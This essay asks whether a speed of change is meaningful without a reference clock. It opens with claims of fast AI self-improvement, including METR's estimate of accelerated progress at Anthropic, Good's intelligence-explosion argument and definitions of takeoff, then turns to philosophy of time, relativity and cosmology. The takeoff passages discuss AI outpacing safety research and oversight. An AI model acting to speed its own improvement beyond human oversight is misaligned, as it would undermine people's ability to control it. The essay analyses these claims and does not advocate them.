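# Is the speed of technological change relative? Reference timescales and claims of fast AI self-improvement

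## What a rate is, and what is claimed about AI improving itself

People normally state the speed of a change by comparing it with another process. A car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour, for example, covers 90 kilometres while the minute hand of a clock goes round once. People don't need to mention the clock in everyday cases, but the comparison is harder to take for granted in artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect AI systems to take over more and more of the work of designing better AI systems, and such systems might do a year's worth of human thinking in far less than a year. Whether the resulting progress counts as fast may then depend on what it is compared with.

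Recent progress can be described in very different ways. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024 on. In November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, METR instead compared progress with its historical rate. It estimated that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

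Suppose an AI system runs ten times as fast as a person, a factor chosen only for illustration. In one calendar year it has ten years of subjective time, or time measured by its own processing. In subjective time, a seven-month doubling takes 70 months, nearly six years. The year in which Anthropic made two years of progress lasts ten subjective years, so progress is a fifth as fast as it was for human researchers before the speed-up. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, but largely because they take fewer steps, which is not quite the same as running faster.

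### Rates and clocks

A clock, in the broad sense, is any process whose stages can be used to time other processes. Examples include the calendar, a heartbeat, a succession of generations, and the hours a research team works. A rate is an amount of change per unit of some clock, and a growth rate is the proportional change per unit of that clock. If the growth rate stays constant, the quantity doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. A timescale is less precise. It is the typical time a process takes to change noticeably, such as minutes for a pan of water on the stove or centuries for a language.

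A flock of 100 sheep that grows to 110 in a calendar year has a rate of growth of 10 sheep per year and a growth rate of 10 percent per year. If that percentage holds, the flock doubles in about 7.3 years. For the AI system that runs ten times as fast as a person, the flock gains one sheep per subjective year, grows by slightly less than 1 percent, and doubles in 73 subjective years. For a breeder who counts time in sheep generations of two years each, it doubles in 3.6 generations. Changing the clock alters both the rate of growth and the growth rate, whereas counting pairs of sheep instead of single animals would halve the rate of growth and leave the growth rate unchanged.

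### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

How growth rates change over time matters a good deal to claims about AI. Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth adds the same proportion in every unit of time, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. The table shows three quantities that all start at size 1 and take one year to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

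| Size reached | Linear: years from the start | Exponential: years from the start | Hyperbolic: years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 1.938 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings occur before year two, because the doubling times of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the formula, and using the formula does not require believing that a real quantity will become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI systems, treats the singularity as a sign that some neglected factor must take over earlier, much as overcrowding eventually ends the exponential growth of an animal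 population.

One equation covers all three shapes. Write A for the size of the quantity and t for time, and let the rate of change be

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where k is a constant and r fixes how strongly the present size feeds back into further growth. With r = 0 the size makes no difference and growth is linear. With r = 1 a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, which is exponential growth. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth; the last column of the table has r = 2, and its solution is A = 2/(2 − t). The case is not merely a curiosity. The same paper cites work from 1993 by the economist Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to the population itself, and that amounts to r = 2.

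Growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure follows the formula e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It completes its first four doublings at about 3.7, 5.3, 6.4 and 7.4 months, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. But the intervals shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the measure is finite at every date.

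A process can also become much faster without its growth curve changing shape. If research ran ten times as fast from start to finish, exponential growth would stay exponential, but its doubling time would fall from one year to about five weeks. The paper describes this as "a decade of human-only progress each year". Such a multiple, like METR's two years in one, is a ratio between two rates and doesn't show whether the rate will keep rising.

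### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The best-known reason to expect the rate to go on rising comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the step in between as the claim that a machine more intelligent than humans can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, the second must surpass the first, and the same reasoning then applies to the second. Chalmers notes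 that this assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that each machine actually does what it is capable of. Good's argument gives the order of the machines but not the time between one and the next. A separate argument about ever faster computers is meant to supply that timing.

Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, but they define it differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term whether AI does a small part of the research or all of it, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The process has already begun under the first two definitions but not under the third, since people still direct the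 research at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

On any of these definitions, each cycle takes time. The time from one AI system to its successor is the generation time, a term that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each cycle achieves. For example, a one-second cycle that doubles its input has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples its input, but the one-second cycle has half the generation time.

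Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers instead put the end point at very large effects on the world, so two forecasts of a "fast takeoff" may refer to different periods. Chalmers describes the same passage in stages, without relying on the word "takeoff": AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then AI++, as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, barring disasters or a decision to stop, each stage will follow "soon after" the one before. To be cautious, he defines this as "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable and mentions that some would say days for the last step. These are all calendar times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI might soon automate all of AI research,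 which concerns when takeoff could start, from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating. For Davidson, the second claim depends on whether the cycle of AI improving AI is strong enough to speed up even with a fixed amount of computing power.

### Two measures of AI ability

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve for each model that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Because the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

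The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. The score is in points rather than hours, and it shows change over time only when someone plots scores against calendar dates.

The statement that the time horizon doubles every seven months therefore uses two measures of time, human working hours for the tasks and calendar time for the progress. METR's "two years in one" rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A "year of progress" here means whatever Anthropic used to achieve in a calendar year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic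 plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

The estimate is less firm than the phrase suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot easily check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

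### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether AI will improve itself quickly tend to mix up three questions. One is the empirical question of how fast AI will progress by a clock that everyone accepts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam and the forecasters he criticises all measure tasks in human working time and progress in calendar time. They disagree about which tasks to look at and what the data show.

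People can agree on every such measurement and still disagree about which process to compare AI progress against, and more precise benchmarks would not settle that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the concern that AI capabilities might speed up relative to technical safety research, to deliberation inside the companies, and to society's ability to understand and respond. Each of these processes has its own pace, so AI progress could outpace a legislature while safety researchers kept up, particularly if the same AI systems were helping the researchers.

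The remaining question, about speed in general, is whether calling a change fast means anything when there is nothing to compare it with. If every process in the world, including every clock and brain, began to run twice as fast tonight, it is not obvious that anyone could notice, or that there would be anything to notice.

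## Whether anything changes if everything speeds up equally

Suppose every process in the universe doubles in speed at midnight, including the turning of the Earth, the decay of atoms and the firing of nerves. A clock still ticks 86,400 times from one noon to the next, and a heart with a steady 70 beats per minute still beats 100,800 times. A four-minute egg still takes four minutes by the kitchen clock, and the wait feels no shorter to the cook, whose brain has doubled its speed too.

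"If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change," writes the philosopher Anders Sandberg in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the consequences of ever faster computing. The remark condenses an argument with three steps:

1. To speed up is to do more per unit of some other process.
2. A uniform speed-up changes no ratio between processes.
3. A difference that changes no ratio is no difference.

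Sandberg treats the first step as a definition, in which "speeding up" means that more things of one kind happen relative to other things, or that an event comes before another that it would previously have followed. Newton would have rejected the whole argument. The reasons for and against it differ from step to step.

### Comparing one stretch of time with another

In *The Measure of Time*, an essay first published in 1898, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1913) calls it an illusion to think that we sense the equality of two durations directly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explains the point with an example, in a passage that *measurement of time and age of world* (2010) reproduces. We can lay two sticks side by side to see whether they are equally long, but we can't do this with two successive swings of a pendulum, because one is over before the other begins.

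We therefore need a clock, and a reason to trust it, to say that the hour from noon to one is as long as the hour from two to three. Poincaré points out that because temperature and air resistance disturb a pendulum, astronomers correct it by the stars, and so assume that every rotation of the Earth takes the same time. But many astronomers of his day thought that the tides were slowing the rotation. He also considers doing without a particular clock and assuming that the same causes always take the same time to produce the same effects, but experience could contradict that too. Suppose that causes in two distant places begin together and their effects arrive together. Later both causes recur, again together, but one effect arrives first. At least one of the two processes has taken a different time from before, although its cause was the same, and we couldn't tell from the assumption which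 one.

According to Poincaré, astronomers who said the Earth's rotation was slowing were choosing the measure of time that keeps Newton's laws true and the equations of mechanics as simple as possible. Someone who treated the rotation as perfectly regular could describe the same observations, but would need more complicated laws. He concludes that "there is not one way of measuring time more true than another", only a more convenient one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach likewise argues in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928) that we define successive intervals of time as equal rather than discover that they are. On this view, someone who insists that everything doubled its speed at midnight has only adopted an awkward clock, by which the constants of physics jump at that moment.

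The history of astronomy fits this account fairly well. The physicist Julian Barbour (2009), in *The Nature of Time*, describes how Ptolemy, around 150 CE, could have measured time by the Sun's daily return to due south or by a star's. Apart from a steady difference of about four minutes a day, the two drift ahead of and behind each other by about 15 minutes over a year. Ptolemy chose the stars because his theory of the Sun and Moon predicted lunar eclipses well only in star time. Astronomers kept using star time for nearly two thousand years. In the 1890s, they found that the Moon was speeding up in a way that Newton's laws did not explain. Most guessed correctly that the Earth's rotation was slowing instead, and they began to look for a measure of time that would make Newton's laws hold for the solar system as a whole. The result was ephemeris time, which astronomers calculate from the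 positions of celestial bodies. *Problem of Time and Background Independence* (2014) credits the astronomer Clemence with proposing in 1952 to calculate it from the Earth, Moon and Sun in ever closer approximations.

In the Moon's case, one body's speed really had changed, and astronomers identified that body by comparing many motions. Barbour infers that people abstract duration from motions that happen to keep in step, and that duration is not itself an ingredient of the world. *The Problem of Time and Quantum Cosmology in the Relational Particle Mechanics Arena* (2011) objects that astronomers developed the calculation without reference to such ideas, and that his reading adds nothing to it. A firm believer in absolute time could have done the same calculation. Astronomical practice is good evidence that people discover speeds by comparison, but it doesn't rule out a further speed that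 nobody ever discovers.

### What has to double

A uniform speed-up leaves every ratio unchanged only if the laws of nature change too. If only velocities doubled, the Earth would leave the solar system, because it needs only about 1.4 times its present orbital speed to escape from the Sun. For the planets to follow their old paths in half the time, their accelerations have to be four times as large, so gravity must become four times as strong. The electric forces that hold atoms together must also become four times as strong, and light must travel twice as fast.

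Would astronomers be able to detect the stronger gravity? A formula that Barbour uses to explain ephemeris time suggests not. Imagine that astronomers take two snapshots of the solar system in quick succession. Write mᵢ for the mass of each body, δdᵢ for the distance it has moved between the snapshots, V for the potential energy, which depends on how far apart the bodies are, and E for the total energy, which stays constant. The energy of motion is the sum of ½mᵢ(δdᵢ/δt)², and together with V it must equal E. Solving for the time between the snapshots gives

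δt = √( Σ mᵢ(δdᵢ)² / 2(E − V) )

Apart from the constants, the right-hand side contains only masses and distances. After midnight the planets pass through the same positions as they would have anyway, so astronomers who keep using the old constants get the old durations. Someone who knew that gravity had become stronger would multiply both E and V by four and get half the duration. But nobody could tell from snapshots of the planets which of them was right, because multiplying E and V by the same number doesn't change the planets' paths.

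The physicist Michael Duff's *Comment on time-variation of fundamental constants* defends a general version of this point. He argues that constants with units, such as the speed of light c or Newton's gravitational constant G, are just conversion factors between human units, so asking whether c has varied over cosmic history is like asking whether the number of litres in a gallon has. In his view, only pure numbers can meaningfully vary, such as the fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It equals e²/ħc, where e is the charge of the electron and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In the midnight doubling, e² becomes four times as large, while ħ and c each double, so α stays the same. The values of c, ħ, e² and G would change in the same way if physicists merely began at midnight to measure time in units of two seconds.

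Duff was answering a paper by Paul Davies and colleagues, which argued that black holes could show whether a change in α came from a falling c or a rising e. Davies replied that it is easy to imagine measuring the speed of light tomorrow and getting a different value from today's. Duff answers that the experimenter would be measuring a pure number, and that whether it changes depends on the ruler and the clock. If the marks on the ruler are one Planck length apart and the clock ticks once per Planck time, light always covers one mark per tick, because both units are built from G, ħ and c. If both units are built from G, ħ and e instead, light covers 1/α marks per tick, so the result changes exactly when α does.

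Other physicists disagreed. Moffat, in *Comment on the Variation of Fundamental Constants*, maintains that changes in constants with units can have directly measurable consequences. He suggests looking at the proportional change in G over time, because its only remaining unit is time, which standard clocks measure. But Duff points out that this proportional change also depends on the units. It is zero in Planck units under any theory, but can be nonzero in other units. João Magueijo objects that physicists adopted the constancy of the speed of light because of experiments, so it can hardly be true by definition. Yet he and two co-authors had accepted that the choice of which constant to vary is "meaningless" as far as measurement goes, and they chose the one that made their theory convenient, much as Poincaré would have advised.

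As the objectors say, "varying c" and "varying e" theories can make different predictions, but when they do, they also differ in some pure number. A uniform speed-up leaves all the pure numbers of physics unchanged, and the objectors describe no measurement that it would change.

### A difference that nobody could detect

Newton accepted that people measure time by motions, but he held that there is also an absolute time which, in a passage Barbour quotes, "flows equably without relation to anything external". If he was right, the whole history of the universe could take more or less of this time without any other change, and the midnight doubling would be a real event with no observable effects.

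In the *Leibniz-Clarke Correspondence* of 1715 and 1716, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued against Samuel Clarke, who took Newton's side, that time is only the order in which things succeed one another. If time existed apart from things, God could have created everything a year sooner, and would have had to choose between the two dates with nothing to favour either. Leibniz believed that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, so he concluded that the two creations would not differ at all. His reasoning also applies to the pace of history, since nothing could favour one pace for everything over double that pace. Clarke replied that God's will is reason enough where the alternatives are equally good. Leibniz's argument therefore depends on his principle, and people who accept that some facts have no explanation have little reason to accept the argument.

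Clarke also had an objection that doesn't involve God's reasons. Events, he wrote, may follow each other "faster or slower in the same order of succession", so time must be more than order. He was right, since breakfast comes before lunch whether four hours separate them or five. But someone who thinks that speed is always relative can also appeal to the number of clock ticks between breakfast and lunch, which differs between those two cases and stays the same in a uniform speed-up. Clarke's other comparison, with a passenger in a closed cabin who can't tell whether the ship is moving, helps him less. Someone on shore can see the ship move, and the passenger will feel it if the ship stops suddenly. In the midnight doubling, there is no outside observer to see the change and no jolt to feel.

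The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1969) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that an unobservable difference is no difference. In *Time Without Change*, he asks whether time could pass while nothing changed. He imagines a universe with three regions. Occasionally, everything in one region stops for a year while people in the other two watch. Afterwards, visitors find that eggs laid just before the freeze are still fresh and newly drawn beer still has its foam. The people inside notice no gap, although anyone who was looking at another region sees its saplings turn into trees in an instant.

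Records show that region A freezes every third year, region B every fourth and region C every fifth. A and B therefore freeze together in year 12, A and C in year 15, and B and C in year 20, each time observed by people in the third region. By the end of year 59, nine of these double freezes have occurred, all on schedule. All three regions are due to freeze in year 60, so nobody will be able to observe that freeze.

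| Region | Last freeze before year 60 | Next freeze after year 60 | Unfrozen years lived through in between | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 56 | 64 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 8 | 4 |

The inhabitants can explain the longer gaps in two ways. Either the whole universe froze for a year, in which case the simple rule of three, four and five years holds without exception, or all three regions skipped a freeze and the cycle is really 59 years long. Both explanations fit everything they observe. Shoemaker argues that the inhabitants should prefer the simpler rule, as they would in any other inquiry, and should believe that a year passed without change. To strengthen the case, he lets the freezes vary in length and adds a period of sluggishness before each one, which lasts longer before a longer freeze. Suppose the sluggishness before year 60 is the kind that normally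 precedes a seven-month freeze, but the local freezes could have lasted at most four months unless all three regions had been frozen at once. Anyone who denies the total freeze must then also make an exception to the link between sluggishness and the length of the freeze.

The state of the world at the last moment of a total freeze is exactly the same as at the first, so if that state were enough to end the freeze, the freeze would never have begun. Shoemaker therefore has to suppose that the freeze ends because the world has been in the same state for a whole year. He thinks that no such causes operate in the actual world but finds nothing contradictory in them. He also admits that if the mere age of a state can have effects, growing older may count as a genuine change, in which case the year was perhaps not changeless.

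In a similar case for speed, each region runs at double speed in its appointed year instead of freezing. In year 60 all the regions speed up together, and people live through two years' worth of events without noticing anything odd. By their clocks, A's next fast year then arrives one year later than it would have if no region had sped up in year 60. That delay would be evidence of the speed-up, but only because whatever keeps the schedule did not speed up too. The ratio between its speed and the regions' speed changed, so the speed-up was not quite uniform. The midnight doubling includes every such mechanism and so produces no delay.

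Shoemaker writes that it could never be sensible to believe in changeless intervals that nobody could ever detect, since they could not belong to the simplest theory that explains what people observe, but that this doesn't make talk of them meaningless. His view applies well to the midnight doubling. A follower of Newton can still resist the final step of the argument if it claims that talk of the doubling is meaningless, but it's much harder to resist the weaker claim that nobody could have reason to believe in the doubling. That weaker claim is enough for anyone who wants to know how fast something is going.

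### One second per second

Some philosophers believe that time itself passes, and this might seem to supply the missing comparison. Ned Markosian holds this view, and *Could God Pause Time?* (2007) summarises three answers he suggests to the question in the title of his 1993 paper, *How Fast Does Time Pass?* Time might pass at the trivial rate of one second per second. Its rate might also be measured against another change. If the runner Bikila covers twelve miles per hour of the pure passage of time, then time passes at one hour for every twelve miles he runs. Or the question may be a mistake, because to state a rate is to compare an ordinary change with the passage of time, which is not itself an ordinary change.

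Critics of the idea that time passes have focused on its trivial rate of one second per second. They argue that the seconds cancel out and leave the number one, which is not an answer to "how fast?" Eric Olson argues in *The Rate of Time's Passage* (2009) that one second per second is not a rate of change, and that time therefore does not pass. *On the Question* likewise calls the passage of time meaningless because its rate has no dimension. Defenders of passage deny that the units cancel. Skow (2010), in *On the meaning of the question "How fast does time pass?"*, examines the moving spotlight theory, on which being present moves along the series of events like a beam of light. In one version, time passes but it makes no sense to ask how fast. In another, it passes at one second per "supersecond", which adds a further time to measure it by. In a third, it passes at one second per second,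 and Skow defends this version as intelligible. Skow (2011), in *One Second Per Second*, remarked that opponents of passage are stuck attacking a theory they do not understand, because the meaning of time's "flow" is so unclear.

The midnight doubling depends less on this dispute than one might expect. A rate of one second per second would be the same before and after midnight, so it could not reveal the doubling. Bikila's speed could reveal it if the passage of time is a standard separate from every process. Measured against that standard, he runs at twelve miles per hour before midnight and twenty-four afterwards, so the doubling does change a ratio. But this is Newton's position with "passage" in place of absolute time, and Bikila's speed measured by his own stopwatch is still twelve miles per hour. One can also agree with Newton that durations are absolute while denying that time itself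 moves at any speed.

### Where the argument stops

Whether or not time is absolute, the argument applies only if everything speeds up equally. A change in α alone would not be uniform. According to Duff, an atomic clock is most sensitive to α and a pendulum clock to the masses of particles as pure numbers, so the two would drift apart. People could then see that something had changed, even if they disagreed about which clock had changed. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes a virtual society in which everything speeds up together, but the argument does not apply there either if the world outside the computer keeps its old pace.

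Most of the speed-ups that matter to people are partial in this way, and they are valuable because they make some processes faster relative to others. Sandberg mentions the airbag, whose control unit has to determine whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and the Japanese warning system that stops trains before an earthquake wave reaches them. If the warning signal, the brakes, the train and the wave all became twice as fast, the wave would still reach the train at the same point on the track. If only the signal and the brakes became faster, a train that would otherwise still be moving when the wave arrived might have stopped by then.

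## How physics defines rates that depend on the observer

In the midnight doubling, all clocks continued to show the same time. In relativity, two accurate clocks can end up showing different times because one has moved faster than the other or spent its time closer to a heavy body. Physicists can calculate exactly how much the two readings will differ.

Physicists define these rates using two notions of time. Proper time is the time a clock measures along its path, such as the time a pilot's watch measures during a flight. Anyone who reads the watch before take-off and after landing finds the same difference. Coordinate time is a label that physicists give to every event, much as a map gives every place a longitude. They can choose the labels in many ways, and no clock has to show them. A clock's rate is the proper time it measures divided by the coordinate time that passes meanwhile, so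 it depends on the labels as well as the clock.

### Muons and satellites

Suppose physicists label events in a frame of reference in which the ground is at rest. If a clock moves through this frame at a steady speed v while the coordinate time t passes, its proper time is

τ = t·√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Physicists call this slowing time dilation. It is easy to observe in muons, unstable relatives of the electron that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. By its own proper time, a muon lives for 2.2 microseconds (millionths of a second) on average. At 99.5 percent of the speed of light, the square root is about 0.1, so by clocks on the ground it lives for about 22 microseconds. A descent of 10 kilometres takes 33.5 microseconds by the same clocks. Without time dilation, about one muon in four million would survive it. With time dilation, more than one in five does,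 if we ignore the energy that muons lose to the air. For an observer travelling with the muon, the lifetime is the ordinary 2.2 microseconds, but the 10 kilometres of air have shrunk to one kilometre and rush past in 3.4 microseconds. Both observers therefore expect the same number of muons to reach the ground.

Gravity also affects clocks. The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) carry atomic clocks at about 4 kilometres per second, some 20,000 kilometres up, where gravity is weaker than on the ground. GPS World's *Inside the box* treats the two effects separately. The speed slows a satellite's clock by the fraction v²/2c². The height makes it run faster by the fraction

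(GM/c²)·(1/R − 1/r)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth, R its radius and r the radius of the orbit. With round figures of 6,400 kilometres for R and four times that for r, the clock loses 7.7 microseconds a day through its speed and gains 44.9 through its height. More exact calculations give 7 and 45, so the clock gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock at sea level.

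Engineers tested the prediction when they put the first caesium clock into orbit in June 1977. They knew the clock would need a correction for relativity, but they were unsure how large it would be, or even whether the clock would run fast or slow, so they built in a device that could adjust it after launch. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts per trillion over about 20 days, against a prediction of 446.5. The doubt about the direction is understandable, because the effects of speed and gravity cancel about 3,000 kilometres above the ground. In lower orbits, speed has the larger effect and clocks run slow.

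The physicist Neil Ashby explains in Physics Today that GPS converts the proper time of each satellite's clock into a shared coordinate time, scaled to match clocks at sea level. He calculates that without corrections for relativity, positions would be wrong by more than 11 kilometres after one day, the distance light travels in 38 microseconds. According to an Ohio State University page, they would be false after only two minutes. But according to GPS World, if all the satellites had identical circular orbits, their clocks would all gain equally. A receiver has only a cheap clock, so it already uses the signals of four satellites to calculate both its position and its clock's error. The shared gain would be included in that error, and the position would still be correct. Only people who use GPS to tell the time would notice a problem. This would be a small version of the midnight doubling,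 except that a clock on the ground would reveal the change. Real orbits are slightly elliptical, so the satellites' clocks also drift relative to one another, and ignoring that drift could make a measured distance wrong by as much as 15 metres.

### Meeting twice, or exchanging signals

The most direct way to compare two clocks is to put them side by side, separate them and bring them together again. Suppose one twin stays at home while the other flies away at 60 percent of the speed of light for five years by the home clock, then returns at the same speed. At this speed the square root is 0.8, so the traveller's clock records eight years while the home clock records ten. Both twins can read both clocks at the start and at the end, so they must agree on the result.

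In 1971, Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners. Compared with clocks on the ground, the flying clocks lost time on the eastward trip and gained time on the westward trip. The Earth's rotation carries the ground clocks eastward too, so an aeroplane flying west moves more slowly around the Earth's centre than the ground clocks do. *Implications of an Absolute Simultaneity Theory for Cosmology and Universe Acceleration* takes the result as evidence that the non-rotating frame centred on the Earth is a preferred one. This is a minority view. The standard theory explains the readings by the clocks' different paths, though both sides accept the readings.

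The twins can compare clocks while apart by exchanging signals. Suppose each sends a radio pulse once a year by their own clock. On the way out, each receives the other's pulses only every two years, partly because each pulse has farther to travel than the last. On the way back, the traveller receives two a year. The traveller receives two pulses in the four years out and eight in the four years back, for a total of ten. The pulse sent from the turning point, three light years away, doesn't reach home until year eight. The twin at home receives four pulses in those eight years and four more in the last two, for a total of eight. Each total matches the number of years that the sender's clock shows at the reunion.

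Signals need careful interpretation because changes in distance affect them more than time dilation does. For satellites in low orbit, *The deep space quantum link* puts the distance effect at about one part in 100,000, far larger than time dilation. The two effects can be separated because the distance effect changes sign when the satellite stops approaching and starts to recede.

The Earth's rotation causes a further problem. A chain of clocks around the equator could be set by a radio wave travelling eastward, on the assumption that it passes each clock at the speed of light. But the clocks move away from the wave as the Earth turns, so the wave takes about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) longer than expected to return to the first clock. The time set by the wave would then disagree with the first clock by that amount. International committees avoid this by correcting every comparison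 so that it refers to the same coordinate time, as Ashby describes in Physics Today.

### Falling into a black hole

At a black hole, a few minutes by one clock can correspond to an endless time by another. Consider a traveller who falls freely, from rest at a great distance, into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Its mass is about 4.3 million times that of the Sun. No light can escape from inside its horizon, which has a radius of about 12.7 million kilometres, or 42 light seconds. If we ignore any rotation of the black hole and write s for the radius of the horizon, the proper time of the fall from radius r to the centre is

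τ = (2/3)·(s/c)·(r/s)^(3/2)

The fall from ten times the horizon's radius takes about 15 minutes by the traveller's watch, with only the last 28 seconds spent inside the horizon. Nothing unusual happens to the watch at the crossing.

A distant friend who listens to the watch by radio never receives the tick from that moment. Near the end, each further minute brings only about half of the ticks that remain before the crossing. If one second remains, the friend receives half a second's worth of ticks in the first minute, a quarter of a second's worth in the next, then an eighth, and so on. Hyperbolic growth is the reverse of this, because it fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, whereas here a finite time takes infinitely many minutes to arrive. (Hutter uses a fall into a black hole as a comparison for his virtual society.)

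The traveller does cross the horizon, and the traveller's watch shows a finite time at the crossing. The friend never receives a signal from the crossing. Both facts hold whichever coordinate time physicists choose. The one they use most often outside a black hole goes to infinity at the horizon, but others give the crossing a finite date.

### A universe both finite and infinite in age

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old in proper time, but in *Absolute Zero of Time* (1969), the physicist Charles Misner called it "meaningfully infinitely old" because infinitely many things have happened since the beginning. *Gravitation and cosmology with York time* (2016) describes his proposal to measure cosmic time by the logarithm of the universe's size or, roughly, of its temperature. On this scale, every doubling in size takes equally long. The universe halves in size infinitely many times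 as we trace it back to size zero, so the beginning is infinitely far in the past by this clock.

The logarithm alone proves little, since any finite interval, such as the hour before noon, can be halved infinitely many times. The proposal has some substance because infinitely many distinct events may really have occurred. Misner's mixmaster universe expands in some directions while it shrinks in another, and the directions change roles infinitely many times as one traces it back toward its beginning. It therefore has both a beginning and an infinite count of events. Philosophers used to find such counts absurd. Kragh (2017), in *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe*, recounts the argument of the sixth-century philosopher John Philoponus that the world must have had a beginning, since otherwise Saturn would have gone round infinitely many times and Jupiter three times as many.

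In a 1973 passage quoted in *Limits of time in cosmology* (2016), Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler argued that no clock could survive back to the beginning of the universe, because every clock has a finite size and strength. Counting the seconds since then would require an endless series of ever smaller and sturdier clocks, with the ticks of each converted into seconds. They thought that one should judge whether the age of the universe is finite by counting ticks on clocks that could exist.

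Different clocks can tick a different number of times over the same period. *Physical time for the beginning universe* (2024) finds that in many models a clock based on light has ticked infinitely many times since the beginning, while a clock based on particles with mass may have ticked only a finite number of times. The light clock's ticks mark equal steps of conformal time, a time coordinate that stretches the early universe. *Physical Time and Human Time* (2022) objects that conformal time is misleading because no physical clock measures it.

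A more basic difficulty is that there may have been nothing to serve as a clock. Rugh and Zinkernagel (2008), in *On the physical basis of cosmic time*, argue that talk of time makes sense only where some physical process could mark it. Before about 10⁻⁵ seconds after the beginning, there may have been no bound systems such as atomic nuclei. Before about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, particles had almost no mass, and known physics offers hardly any process with a definite duration. This casts doubt on statements about the first 10⁻³⁴ seconds as well as on infinite counts of ticks. Counting the swings of a mixmaster universe requires only that they happen in some order, so the count might make sense even where seconds don't. However, all but finitely many of the swings lie in a period whose physics is speculative.

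In quantum models, the choice of clock can affect what happens at the beginning of the universe. *Unitarity and quantum resolution of gravitational singularities* (2022) calls a clock slow if it measures a finite time back to the beginning, and fast if it measures an infinite time. Of the three clocks it compares, only one is slow, and only the theory built on that clock replaces the beginning with a bounce from an earlier universe. The theories differ physically, so it isn't enough to say that every choice of clock is equally good.

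### Whether the mixmaster universe is chaotic

Physicists argued for years about whether the mixmaster universe is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two histories grow into large ones. The usual test is the Lyapunov exponent, h. Two histories that start a small distance d apart separate as d·e^(ht), and the system is chaotic if h is positive. Like any growth rate, h depends on the clock used to measure t. For the mixmaster universe, some clocks gave a positive exponent and others gave zero, so the choice of clock determined whether the test classified it as chaotic.

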